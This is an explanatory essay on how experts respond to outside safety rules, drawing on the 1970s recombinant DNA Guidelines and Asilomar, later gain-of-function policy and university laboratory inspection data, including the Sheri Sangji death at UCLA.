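# How technical professions respond to outside safety rules, and what predicts compliance

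## What counts as complying with an outside safety rule?

An outside safety rule is a requirement meant to prevent harm, set by someone other than the experts whose work it governs and backed by law, funding or market access. Governments set such rules for doctors, nuclear operators and aircraft certifiers. Research funders set them for biologists, and courts set them when they decide what a careful practitioner should have done. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are among the newest groups to face them. Some experts adopt a rule as their own, some file the paperwork and carry on as before, and some organise to get the rule changed or dropped. Sociologists, lawyers and economists have studied these responses, often separately, and do not all define "compliance" the same way.

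### What makes an occupation a technical profession

A technical profession is an occupation whose members have expertise that outsiders find hard to check, control their own work, and are judged by their peers. For example, a visitor to a chemistry laboratory can see that a flask is bubbling, but not whether the reaction is about to run away. The chemists decide how to run it, and if it goes wrong, other chemists decide whether anyone made a mistake. Members of a profession often use the difficulty of their work to justify their control over it and their right to judge each other. *The Position of the Soviet Physician* describes doctors claiming that their work is so complex that only they can judge new entrants and the misdeeds of colleagues.

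The sociologist Eliot Freidson, whose theory centres on control over work, defined professionalism as institutions that let people "make a living while controlling their own work" (quoted in *Same same but different*). According to Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, Freidson held that an occupation first shows that its work is reliable and valuable. The public then grants it this control, or autonomy, if it believes the members serve others before themselves, whether or not they do. American medicine received its autonomy around 1910 in exchange for a promise of good care. The weakness of the arrangement is that nobody else has the power to step in if the profession becomes lax in policing itself.

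In *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, Freidson disagreed with earlier sociologists who had defended loose control on the ground that professional work needs judgement and risk-taking that no rulebook can capture. He wrote that much of medicine is precise and much is routine, and that doctors see more uncertainty in their work than it contains, partly because each of them personally carries the blame for failure. Outsiders may therefore be able to judge some tasks but not others.

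The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how professions compete to keep and extend their jurisdictions, the sets of tasks over which others accept them as the authority. Psychiatrists and social workers, for instance, fought over who should treat the mentally ill. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), Abbott argued that professions compete using abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine a problem as their own, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. An outside safety rule also bears on jurisdiction. When experts fight one, they may be disputing whether it prevents harm or who has the right to say how the work is done, and it is usually hard to tell from their speeches which matters more.

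### Five outcomes, one lab coat

Suppose a government regulator requires anyone who handles flammable chemicals in a research laboratory to wear a lab coat.

The best result is internalization, in which the experts follow the rule when nobody is checking, teach it to newcomers and sanction colleagues who break it. In a laboratory, for example, chemists wear their coats even at eleven at night, and a senior chemist stops a colleague who comes in without one. Such corrections are the sign to look for, because they are awkward and people seldom make them for show. The physicians Freidson studied mostly did not correct one another. In a large group practice that he studied with Buford Rhea, doctors could see one another's performance but tended to keep their complaints to themselves. Elsewhere, doctors refused to work with a colleague they disapproved of, which left him free to practise as he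 liked among people who shared his standards.

In symbolic compliance, the required documents, offices or procedures exist, but the risky work does not change. For example, a laboratory may have a coat policy, a rack of clean coats by the door and a signed training form for every member, while people still pour solvent without coats. An inspector would find nothing missing from the file, and could detect the problem only by comparing the file with how people work at the bench.

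Evasion takes more effort. The rule applies, and the experts break it, misreport, or rearrange their work to escape it. They may put on their coats only when someone phones to say that the inspector is in the building, or move their solvent work to a rented room that the regulator does not cover. The evidence has to come from a check that the experts did not arrange, such as an unannounced visit or a hospital's record of a burn. Such checks can find many violations. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency chose one important rule each on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste and inspected several hundred randomly selected facilities. About 35% were breaking the hazardous waste rule and slightly more than 60% the water rule. These rates include violations due to ignorance and neglect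 as well as deliberate evasion, so they give only an upper limit on evasion among the facilities inspected.

Capture occurs when the people a rule governs use their influence to turn the rule or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards their own. For example, chemists might fill the committee that interprets the coat rule and decide that "handling" begins at five litres, which exempts almost everyone. Every laboratory then complies, so there are no violations to find. The evidence is in the history of the rule's text, which can show who asked for the five-litre threshold and whether anyone had a fire-safety reason for it. There may have been a good reason, which is why scholars still argue about what would prove capture.

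If the chemists' society instead persuades the legislature to drop the rule or limit it to undergraduate teaching, the outcome is defeat, meaning that the profession has kept the rule from being adopted or from applying to most of its members. The evidence is in drafts, consultation replies and votes, since there is nothing for an inspector to check. Professional associations are well placed to do this. *Managing Professional Work* describes them as political bodies as well as instruments of internal control.

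Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Laboratory staff may wear their coats because an inspector comes every week, and stop when the visits end. They comply while the inspections last, but they have not internalized the rule. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, who classified companies by their attitude to environmental rules, called a similar group "reluctant compliers". One profession can also show several outcomes at once, since its members may work in separate circles with very different standards, as Freidson thought American doctors did.

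### What an inspector can check

How easily people can tell these outcomes apart depends a good deal on the form of the rule. A regulator worried about laboratory fires, for example, could choose among at least five forms.

| Form of rule | Laboratory version | What an inspector can check | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed practice: the rule names the act | Wear a coat when handling flammables | Whether the people present are wearing coats | Every hour when no inspector is there |
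| Required management system: the organisation must run its own safety process | Write a fire plan, train staff, appoint a safety officer | Whether the plan, the officer and the training records exist | Whether any of it changes work at the bench |
| Self-assessed rule: the burden depends on a risk estimate by the regulated party | Rate each experiment's fire risk; only a "high" rating triggers precautions | Whether a rating exists and follows the set method | Whether the rating is right |
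| Disclosure duty: the party must report facts | Report every fire and burn | Whether reports arrive and match hospital or insurance records | Incidents that left no other trace |
| Personal licence: only qualified individuals may do the work | Only licensed chemists may use the solvent store | Whether each user is on the register | How a licensed chemist works on an ordinary day |

Compliance is easiest to verify when a rule prescribes a practice, and regulators can sometimes make it even easier by prescribing the equipment. When American filling stations sold both leaded and unleaded petrol, federal rules set the size of pump nozzles so that a leaded nozzle would not fit the tank of a car built for unleaded. Inspectors could check the pumps instead of watching drivers.

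Management systems suit work that varies too much for a single prescriptive rule. They also create compliance staff, who interpret outside rules and see that others in the organisation follow them. *Building Better Compliance* reports that such systems have so far had at most a small positive effect on compliance. Self-assessed rules pose a more serious problem, because the party that gains from a low rating sets the rating, and an inspector who wants to dispute it needs to know the chemistry about as well as the chemists do.

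Companies' own reports to the US government show violations at as many as 75% of major water dischargers each year, according to Cynthia Giles, who once ran the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement office. Disclosure made these violations visible but did not end them. A personal licence gives the regulator more power, because unlicensed people may not do the work and licensed people can lose their livelihood. However, a licence mostly certifies training, and the few studies Freidson could find showed at best a very weak association between medical education and doctors' later performance. He called this evidence scanty and poor, but it suggested that the setting in which doctors worked had a stronger influence.

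### Why experts comply, or only seem to

Economists begin with cost. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that he meant to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a safety rule this reduces to a short inequality. A purely self-interested party complies when

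*p* × *F* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the regulator catches a violation, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of complying.

In a hypothetical laboratory, coats, laundry and lost time cost $2,000 a year, and the fine for not wearing coats is $20,000. If the yearly chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is $1,000, and the laboratory saves money by ignoring the rule. At 15%, the expected fine is $3,000, and complying is cheaper. The regulator could reach the same $3,000 by keeping the chance at 5% and raising the fine to $60,000, which costs less than hiring inspectors. The two approaches are equivalent in this calculation, but Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability mattered more than the punishment, and that none of the prominent theories explained why.

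For technical professions, it is useful to treat *p*, the probability of detection, as the probability that an inspector comes multiplied by the probability that the inspector recognises a violation. Anyone can recognise a missing coat, so a 15% chance of a visit is a 15% chance of detection. Suppose instead that the rule depends on the laboratory's own rating of fire risk, and that an inspector spots an understated rating one time in ten. The chance of detection falls to 1.5% and the expected fine to $300. If an honest rating still costs $2,000 a year in precautions, the fine would have to exceed about $133,000 for honesty to be the less expensive choice.

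The calculation leaves out, among other things, the chemist's own wish to avoid a fire and what people think of the rule and of each other. Writers on regulation often repeat a saying, attributed to the American wartime administrator Chester Bowles, that 20% of people will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as they think the 5% will get caught. *Building Better Compliance* notes that the figures come from Bowles's impressions of how drivers responded to a wartime ban on pleasure driving, not from systematic research. Still, the 75% in the saying are worried about being the only ones who obey, not about their own odds of a fine.

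In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey largely because they regard an authority as legitimate, meaning that it has the right to decide. That judgement depends heavily on whether its procedures seem fair, including whether it listened and treated people neutrally and with respect. On this account, chemists will wear lab coats on a Sunday if they accept that the regulator understood laboratories and heard them out, and a heavier fine may add little. Fear and legitimacy can both matter, however. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that American industrial facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves under heavy surveillance, but also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

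*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers another rival account, in which organisations can comply symbolically without anyone lying. It argues that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. Conforming to such expectations often conflicts with efficiency, so organisations let a gap open between their formal structure and their daily activity. Inspection would expose the gap, so members rely on confidence and good faith instead.

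Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, applied the idea to legislation. The US Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves how to comply. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* lists the three features of a law that, on her account, create this problem: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedure and weak enforcement. Employers responded with new offices and grievance procedures, and others copied whatever survived a legal challenge. Most importantly for safety rules, some courts then began to treat having a grievance procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, however little it did about discrimination, so employers had helped define what the law meant. Edelman (2016) gave a chapter to this "legal deference to symbolic compliance" in her later book *Working Law*.

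The accounts lead to different advice about a lab coat rule. A regulator who believes in deterrence will send more inspectors, while one who accepts Tyler's account will ask chemists to help draft the rule. Edelman's work suggests wording the rule so that paperwork cannot substitute for wearing a coat. The accounts also overlap. A laboratory may keep perfect records but let its chemists work without coats because the regulator often checks records and hardly ever checks for coats, a reason that fits Becker's account.

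### Compliance and safety are separate questions

Compliance does not establish whether a rule is any good. *Building Better Compliance* divides regulation into three steps: the government adopts and enforces a rule, the rule changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour improves conditions. Compliance is the second step, and it can fail to produce the third when people follow the letter of a rule but miss its purpose. Conditions can also improve for unrelated reasons, as when American air became cleaner partly because polluting industries had moved abroad. Laboratory fires might likewise become rarer because chemists switched to less flammable solvents, even if they still did not wear lab coats.

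A profession can therefore resist a rule for good reasons. Suppose the regulator specifies a cheap coat made of a polyester blend, which can melt onto the skin when it burns. A chemist who wears flame-resistant cotton instead breaks the rule but is safer than a colleague who obeys it. Freidson came to defend professional control because he thought experts who run their own work do it well for its own sake, which benefits the people they serve. He had also warned, in a passage that Wolinsky quotes, that autonomy gives a profession a "self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability of its knowledge". The sincerity of objectors is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right. People who are not chemists could settle the argument over polyester with a burn test. But outsiders have no way to test many objections to safety rules, so the regulator has to decide how far to trust the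 people it is trying to regulate.

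## Why did molecular biologists accept rules on recombinant DNA?

In the 1970s the US government let molecular biologists, who study how genes and proteins work, write most of the safety rules for their own most worrying experiments. These experiments used recombinant DNA, which is genetic material from different organisms cut and joined in the laboratory. The biologists themselves had warned that the work might be dangerous. They followed the rules, with a few known exceptions, even though many of them soon stopped believing the experiments were dangerous.

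### The alarm came from inside

The recombinant DNA technique became practical in 1972, when researchers in California found that a certain enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut this way can be joined. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Boyer described the method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal summer research meeting. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Much of the inside story comes from Fredrickson, who in 1975 became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research.

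Two researchers at the conference asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them, and *Science* published their letter that September.

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his group planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

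The Academy put Berg in charge of its inquiry. In July 1974 he and a small committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One kind would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to appoint advisers who could write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

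*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper by Cook-Deegan commissioned for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation of this pause, but nobody was checking and the pause lasted only about seven months. Compliance was worse under a less famous arrangement from the same period. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wanted to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum promising precautions. Fredrickson mentions in a note that a number of those who signed did not keep their promise.

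### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, came to the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg had chosen the final list, mostly leading molecular biologists, with a few lawyers. Sixteen reporters also attended and agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

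The experts disagreed from the start. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, who had joined Berg in calling for the pause, now wanted to end it without adopting the panel's categories of restriction. Maxine Singer of NIH, who had co-chaired the Gordon Conference, asked him what had changed in six months.

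Sydney Brenner, from the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, made agreement easier by arguing that researchers could use bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and so rely less on walls and air filters. A group of virus specialists had a design on paper by the next morning.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability, and said the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then decided to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg called for a vote at lunchtime on 27 February. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The next day a new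 NIH body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

### What the Guidelines required

The committee spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. NIH had no duty to consult the public about them, and many scientists resented Fredrickson's decision to hold a hearing. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he saw openness as the only way to reduce the tension. NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

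The rules combined physical and biological containment. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 cover story, described the four physical levels. P1 meant standard laboratory precautions, which were enough for putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*. P3 laboratories needed air locks, limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air. P4 was for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells. One of the first P4 laboratories was a sealed trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus, where staff worked through gloves attached to closed cabinets and showered afterwards. For some of the riskier experiments, researchers also had to use a weakened organism like Brenner's, and a few experiments remained prohibited.

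The Guidelines were not law, but NIH could enforce them by taking away a laboratory's grants. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies complied voluntarily. Federal grants supplied more than half of Harvard Medical School's budget. The school was ready to fight a different federal condition on its money but quietly accepted the NIH requirement to set up a biosafety committee (Harvard Crimson, 1976). The penalty *F* in the earlier inequality was enormous for an academic biologist, so the rule could deter even when the probability of detection *p* was low. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered NIH's new dual role of funding and overseeing the research an irreconcilable conflict of interest.

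Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations partly because scientists would accept them more readily and partly because NIH could revise them faster. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives the same reasons, but revision was slow for the first two and a half years. NIH promised in the 1976 guidelines to revise them frequently but included no procedure for doing so. Fredrickson admits that the rules needed changing within six months. NIH published draft revisions in September 1977 and July 1978 and held a hearing after each, while environmental groups and the staff of the responsible cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, examined every step. The new version took effect in January 1979. From then on, anyone could propose a change, which had to be published at least 30 days before the committee met. The committee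 discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. NIH republished the guidelines three more times by July 1981.

The biosafety committees that universities had to set up had a limited role at first. American scientists did not want local colleagues second-guessing their experiments and preferred to deal with NIH, which already judged their grant applications. They therefore had to file a memorandum of agreement and wait for approval from NIH, where the office handling the paperwork was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed". Investigators particularly disliked needing prior approval for every change to a project. The 1979 version of the rules returned some responsibility to the institutions, and from 1980 many researchers using *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, had to notify only their local committee.

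### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard's plan for a special laboratory brought the argument over recombinant DNA to the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of Harvard, warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to observe the moratorium, and the council later extended it.

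The council gave the question to a board of eight citizens. They heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for 25 more, and concluded unanimously in January 1977 that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Their verdict is some evidence against the claim that only experts can judge expert work. In February the council rejected Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*) and turned most of the board's recommendations into an ordinance. Laboratories had to train all their staff, write a safety manual and submit it to a new city Biohazards Committee, regardless of who funded the research. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022) still includes the committee, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee.

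Biologists were more afraid of having many different local rules, and of what Congress might do. Legislators introduced a dozen bills in the 1977–78 session, some with heavy penalties. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages from the bills. Fredrickson recalls that a bitter public forum two weeks later ended any remaining indifference. The Harvard Crimson described Harvard as determined to get federal standards that would override local ones, but some scientists opposed legislation altogether. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led their lobbying. One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

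The profession defeated the statute while working under the Guidelines. It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because legislators had other reasons to lose interest. Scientists were increasingly confident that the work was safe, and the first cloned mammalian genes made the benefits easier to see. Cook-Deegan also credits the advisory committee, which was working and had begun to admit non-scientists.

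### Four scientists who got into trouble

The first breach grew out of a race to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, heard the news through two telephone calls and began cloning the rat insulin gene in the uncertified plasmid. Cook-Deegan treats the mistake as innocent at first, but reports that Ullrich learned of it at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, almost a month before he confirmed that he had the gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified but less safe plasmid. His laboratory's leaders announced the result in May without mentioning the breach.

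Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, exposed it that September, and The Harvard Crimson (1977) noted that rivals were asking how the group had worked so fast. The Senate held hearings, but UCSF and NIH took no further action. The scientists lost some weeks of work. In the 1990s, a federal judge in a patent case questioned whether the two investigations had uncovered the facts.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines, but *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules* (Takeshita) reports that he thought them "excessively cautious". A graduate student in his laboratory alleged that he was doing P3 experiments in a less secure P2 room. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no memorandum of agreement for his work. In December 1977 NIH barred him from spending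 a $112,000 grant on recombinant DNA, though he could still use the money for other research (Dahl 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*). Investigators cleared him in June 1978. *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist* (Hays) quotes an NIH official who called the matter "just a problem involving a piece of paper". Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee about his grants to hurry its approval, but nobody in his laboratory told investigators that he had broken the containment rules.

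Samuel Ian Kennedy, at the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged in August 1980 that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980) reported that his suspension lasted one day, until the university had secured his laboratory after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from it. Kennedy also said he had received six to eight anonymous calls telling him to stop his work. He had left the university by October, according to Science News' *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD* (1980).

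Martin Cline's case was much more serious. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding genes to patients' bone marrow cells. To avoid review by the biosafety committee, he proposed using DNA fragments that would not count as recombinant. In July 1980 he treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy with recombinant DNA, after telling the patients and his collaborators there that he would not use it. UCLA's ethics board rejected his proposal the day after he finished the treatments.

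Rumours spread among blood researchers. John Fletcher, an ethicist at NIH, phoned Cline, who denied everything. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for NIH money. Most of these penalties were for breaking the rules that protect patients, which would have been serious even without recombinant DNA.

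Nothing in these accounts indicates that an NIH inspection uncovered any of the breaches. A journalist, a student, an advocacy group and professional gossip revealed most of them. Cook-Deegan counts only two real violations and leaves out Kennedy, so even a careful published tally was too low, and nobody knows how many breaches never became known outside the laboratory. Still, the few known cases suggest that scientists who broke the rules had to fear their colleagues and students as well as NIH.

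### Why the rules loosened

The committee that wrote the Guidelines had too few experts on infection. In June 1977, such experts met other scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and they concluded that K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Experiments done under the Guidelines also produced no reported harm. NIH lowered the containment requirements in 1979 and twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the host in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies.

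In April 1981, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no punishments. By then the advisory committee included more members from outside biology. In February 1982 it voted 17–3 for a rival plan by Susan Gottesman that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Conscience, fear of Congress, or too much caution?

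There is a good case for calling the episode responsible self-government. The biologists identified a possible hazard before anyone had been hurt and before outsiders had noticed it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, so caution was reasonable whatever later evidence showed. Pollack's call to Berg and the report by Thomas's student were awkward corrections, which also suggests internalization. The UCSF group's months of silence are evidence on the other side.

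Fear of harsher law cannot explain the 1974 pause, because no such bill existed yet, but it explains much more of what came later. The lawyers' warnings helped produce agreement at Asilomar. In Cook-Deegan's paraphrase, Fredrickson told biologists in 1977 that if they disliked the advisory committee, they should look at what Congress had in mind. Cook-Deegan believes scientists followed the rules first out of concern about the hazard and then because they understood that they could lose public trust by breaking them. Companies outside NIH's reach also followed the rules, and they had the same reason to avoid a new regulator.

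The feared epidemics never happened, so the rules can look overcautious. Walters estimates that they set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". This is a sympathetic insider's judgement, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Asilomar. The delay was also uneven. UCSF cloned insulin within a year of the Guidelines, while other projects waited for P3 rooms or NIH approvals. Fredrickson complains in the memoir that the restrictions held back experiments that could have measured the risk. The objectors were right about K-12, but most could not have proved it in 1975.

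Molecular biologists most likely accepted the rules for a combination of these three reasons. They first acted out of conscience, and the prospect of legislation and lost grants kept them in line as their belief in the hazard faded. The rules were also bearable because they let most experiments continue and were relaxed as evidence came in. Cook-Deegan suspects there would have been more breaches if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful.

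### Rules on dangerous pathogens

Later American rules on dangerous pathogens have met more resistance. The select agent rules, which rest mainly on a 2002 law passed after the 2001 anthrax letters, cover a list of microbes and toxins that terrorists might use. A laboratory that holds any of them must register, accept inspections and put its staff through FBI checks, whoever funds it. Violations can bring criminal penalties, and researchers cannot get the rules relaxed by taking new data to a sympathetic committee at their funder.

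The fiercest dispute has been over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012, as Berg's colleagues had in 1974, and ended it a year later. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Some scientists had campaigned for limits, while others argued that existing oversight was enough. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that NIH also added a layer of review for these grants.

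A 2024 policy combined oversight of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and of research that others could misuse. It was about to take effect when President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 calling for a replacement. In June, NIH issued instructions for ending or suspending dangerous gain-of-function projects, but the White House missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and wanted tighter limits, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

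The replacement policy appeared on 28 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars federal agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or helping it resist treatment (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It also restricts research in countries with inadequate oversight. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), written for a federation of scientific societies, describes a move away from lists of pathogens towards judging the possible consequences of each project. The policy was scheduled to start in mid-November 2026, and institutions have until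 January 2027 to set up review committees, according to *Every Institution With Federal Life Sciences Funding Must Stand Up a New* (2026), an article by the grant-writing company Granted.

Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) object that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Supporters of the ban fear that a laboratory accident could start one. In the 1970s, scientists could test whether K-12 was likely to become dangerous, and the results reassured nearly everyone. No comparable test can show whether what scientists learn from a more transmissible virus is worth the risk of making it, and the unresolved argument over the origin of COVID-19 has made agreement harder.

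The origin and form of the rules probably matter as well. The biologists at Asilomar wrote restrictions that they expected to loosen, whereas the 2026 policy began with a presidential order and ends government funding for a whole class of experiments. Researchers have also had to adjust to new rules every few years. None of this shows that they are disobeying, and the government has the same power over grants that NIH had in 1976. But Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, as saying that researchers, institutions and funders will all be accountable for evaluating high-risk work. The rule is therefore partly self-assessed, because some of the people who judge whether a project is too dangerous to fund will be the scientists who want to do it.

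## What do scientists do with safety rules at the laboratory bench?

On 29 December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was moving t-butyllithium, a liquid that burns on contact with air, from one sealed container to another. It spilled from her syringe and burned her synthetic sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died 18 days later of burns to her hands, face and torso.

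Two months earlier, the university's safety staff had inspected the chemist Patrick Harran's laboratory. They told him that people were working without the coats the law required and that there were too many open chemical containers. The problems remained, and the safety staff did not go back to check. In terms of the earlier inequality, the inspectors had detected the violation, but no penalty followed.

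In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran and the university with wilfully breaking a safety standard and causing an employee's death. It was the first criminal prosecution over an accident in an American academic laboratory. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, trace the charges to missing safety training, the hazards left uncorrected after the inspection, and the missing coat. Prosecutors dropped the case against the university in 2012, after it accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. In 2014 Harran reached an agreement with prosecutors that spared him a trial. The following year the American Association for the Advancement of Science named him among its nominees for fellowship, an honour scientists give their peers. Sangji's family wrote to object, and the association dropped the nomination within two weeks.

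### Whose laboratories break the rules

Inspection records from a major research university in the eastern United States give a better indication than one accident can of whether Harran's response was unusual. Staff inspected laboratories twice a year, sent the results to each principal investigator (the scientist in charge of the laboratory), and told them to fix any problems. Researchers collected the records of 236 laboratories in nine departments from 2006 to 2010. These listed 5,057 violations, ranging from untidiness to faulty fume hoods, mishandled chemical waste and missing coats. The same team inspected each laboratory throughout, using the same form, so differences in the records cannot be due to a change of inspector.

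The researchers expected violations to rise with status, measured by tenure (a permanent post), and with power, measured by research funding. Tenured scientists ran 182 of the laboratories and untenured scientists ran 54. In the results below, *p* is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if there were none. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| Comparison | Coefficient | *p* |
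|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured heads, no adjustments | 2.27 | below 0.01 |
| Tenured and untenured heads, adjusted for other differences | 2.91 | below 0.05 |
| Better- and worse-funded laboratories, adjusted | 0.66 | below 0.05 |
| Same, also adjusted for the head's citation record (55 heads) | 1.21 | below 0.05 |
| The same laboratory as its funding changed | 0.80 | below 0.10 |
| Same, adjusted for publications | 0.82 | below 0.10 |

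The laboratories averaged at least four recorded violations a year, so a gap of almost three between tenured and untenured heads is large. The researchers adjusted for the number of people in the laboratory, the department, publications, and the head's age, sex, background and years at the university. Funding is on a logarithmic scale, so if they used natural logarithms, its coefficient of 0.66 means that doubling a laboratory's funding is associated with about half an extra violation a year.

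The evidence linking funding to violations is weaker than it first looks. A rich laboratory may do more experiments with more chemicals, which gives it more rules to break, and publication counts measure only part of that extra work. Comparing each laboratory with itself in other years removes any constant differences between laboratories, but the funding result is then only marginally significant, though the researchers counted it as confirmation. They ran no such test for tenure. The violation totals also count an untidy bench and a faulty fume hood equally. Still, the tenure result does not support the idea that job security gives scientists more time for safety.

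To explain the numbers, the researchers drew on 105 interviews with safety staff. Some scientists denied that the rules were relevant to them. One had received the same findings for several years before a faculty committee stepped in, and he then explained that he "didn't think they were important". Others disputed the finding, saying, for example, that an experiment did not require a lab coat. Many left the matter to a student or lab manager and paid it no further attention. A coordinator described one professor, who held a prestigious chair, as "sort of untouchable". Her lab manager had put safety training at the bottom of his list.

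The inspectors had lower status than the people they inspected, and some professors took their reports as an insult. One inspector emailed his findings to a professor, who was angry at hearing from someone not on the faculty. Inspectors usually began with reminders and explanations, and threatened to involve a higher authority if these failed. Sometimes they solved the problem themselves. When a department head kept skipping his yearly online training, a coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he did it. The department head learned some facts about chemical waste and suggested better ways of handling biological waste.

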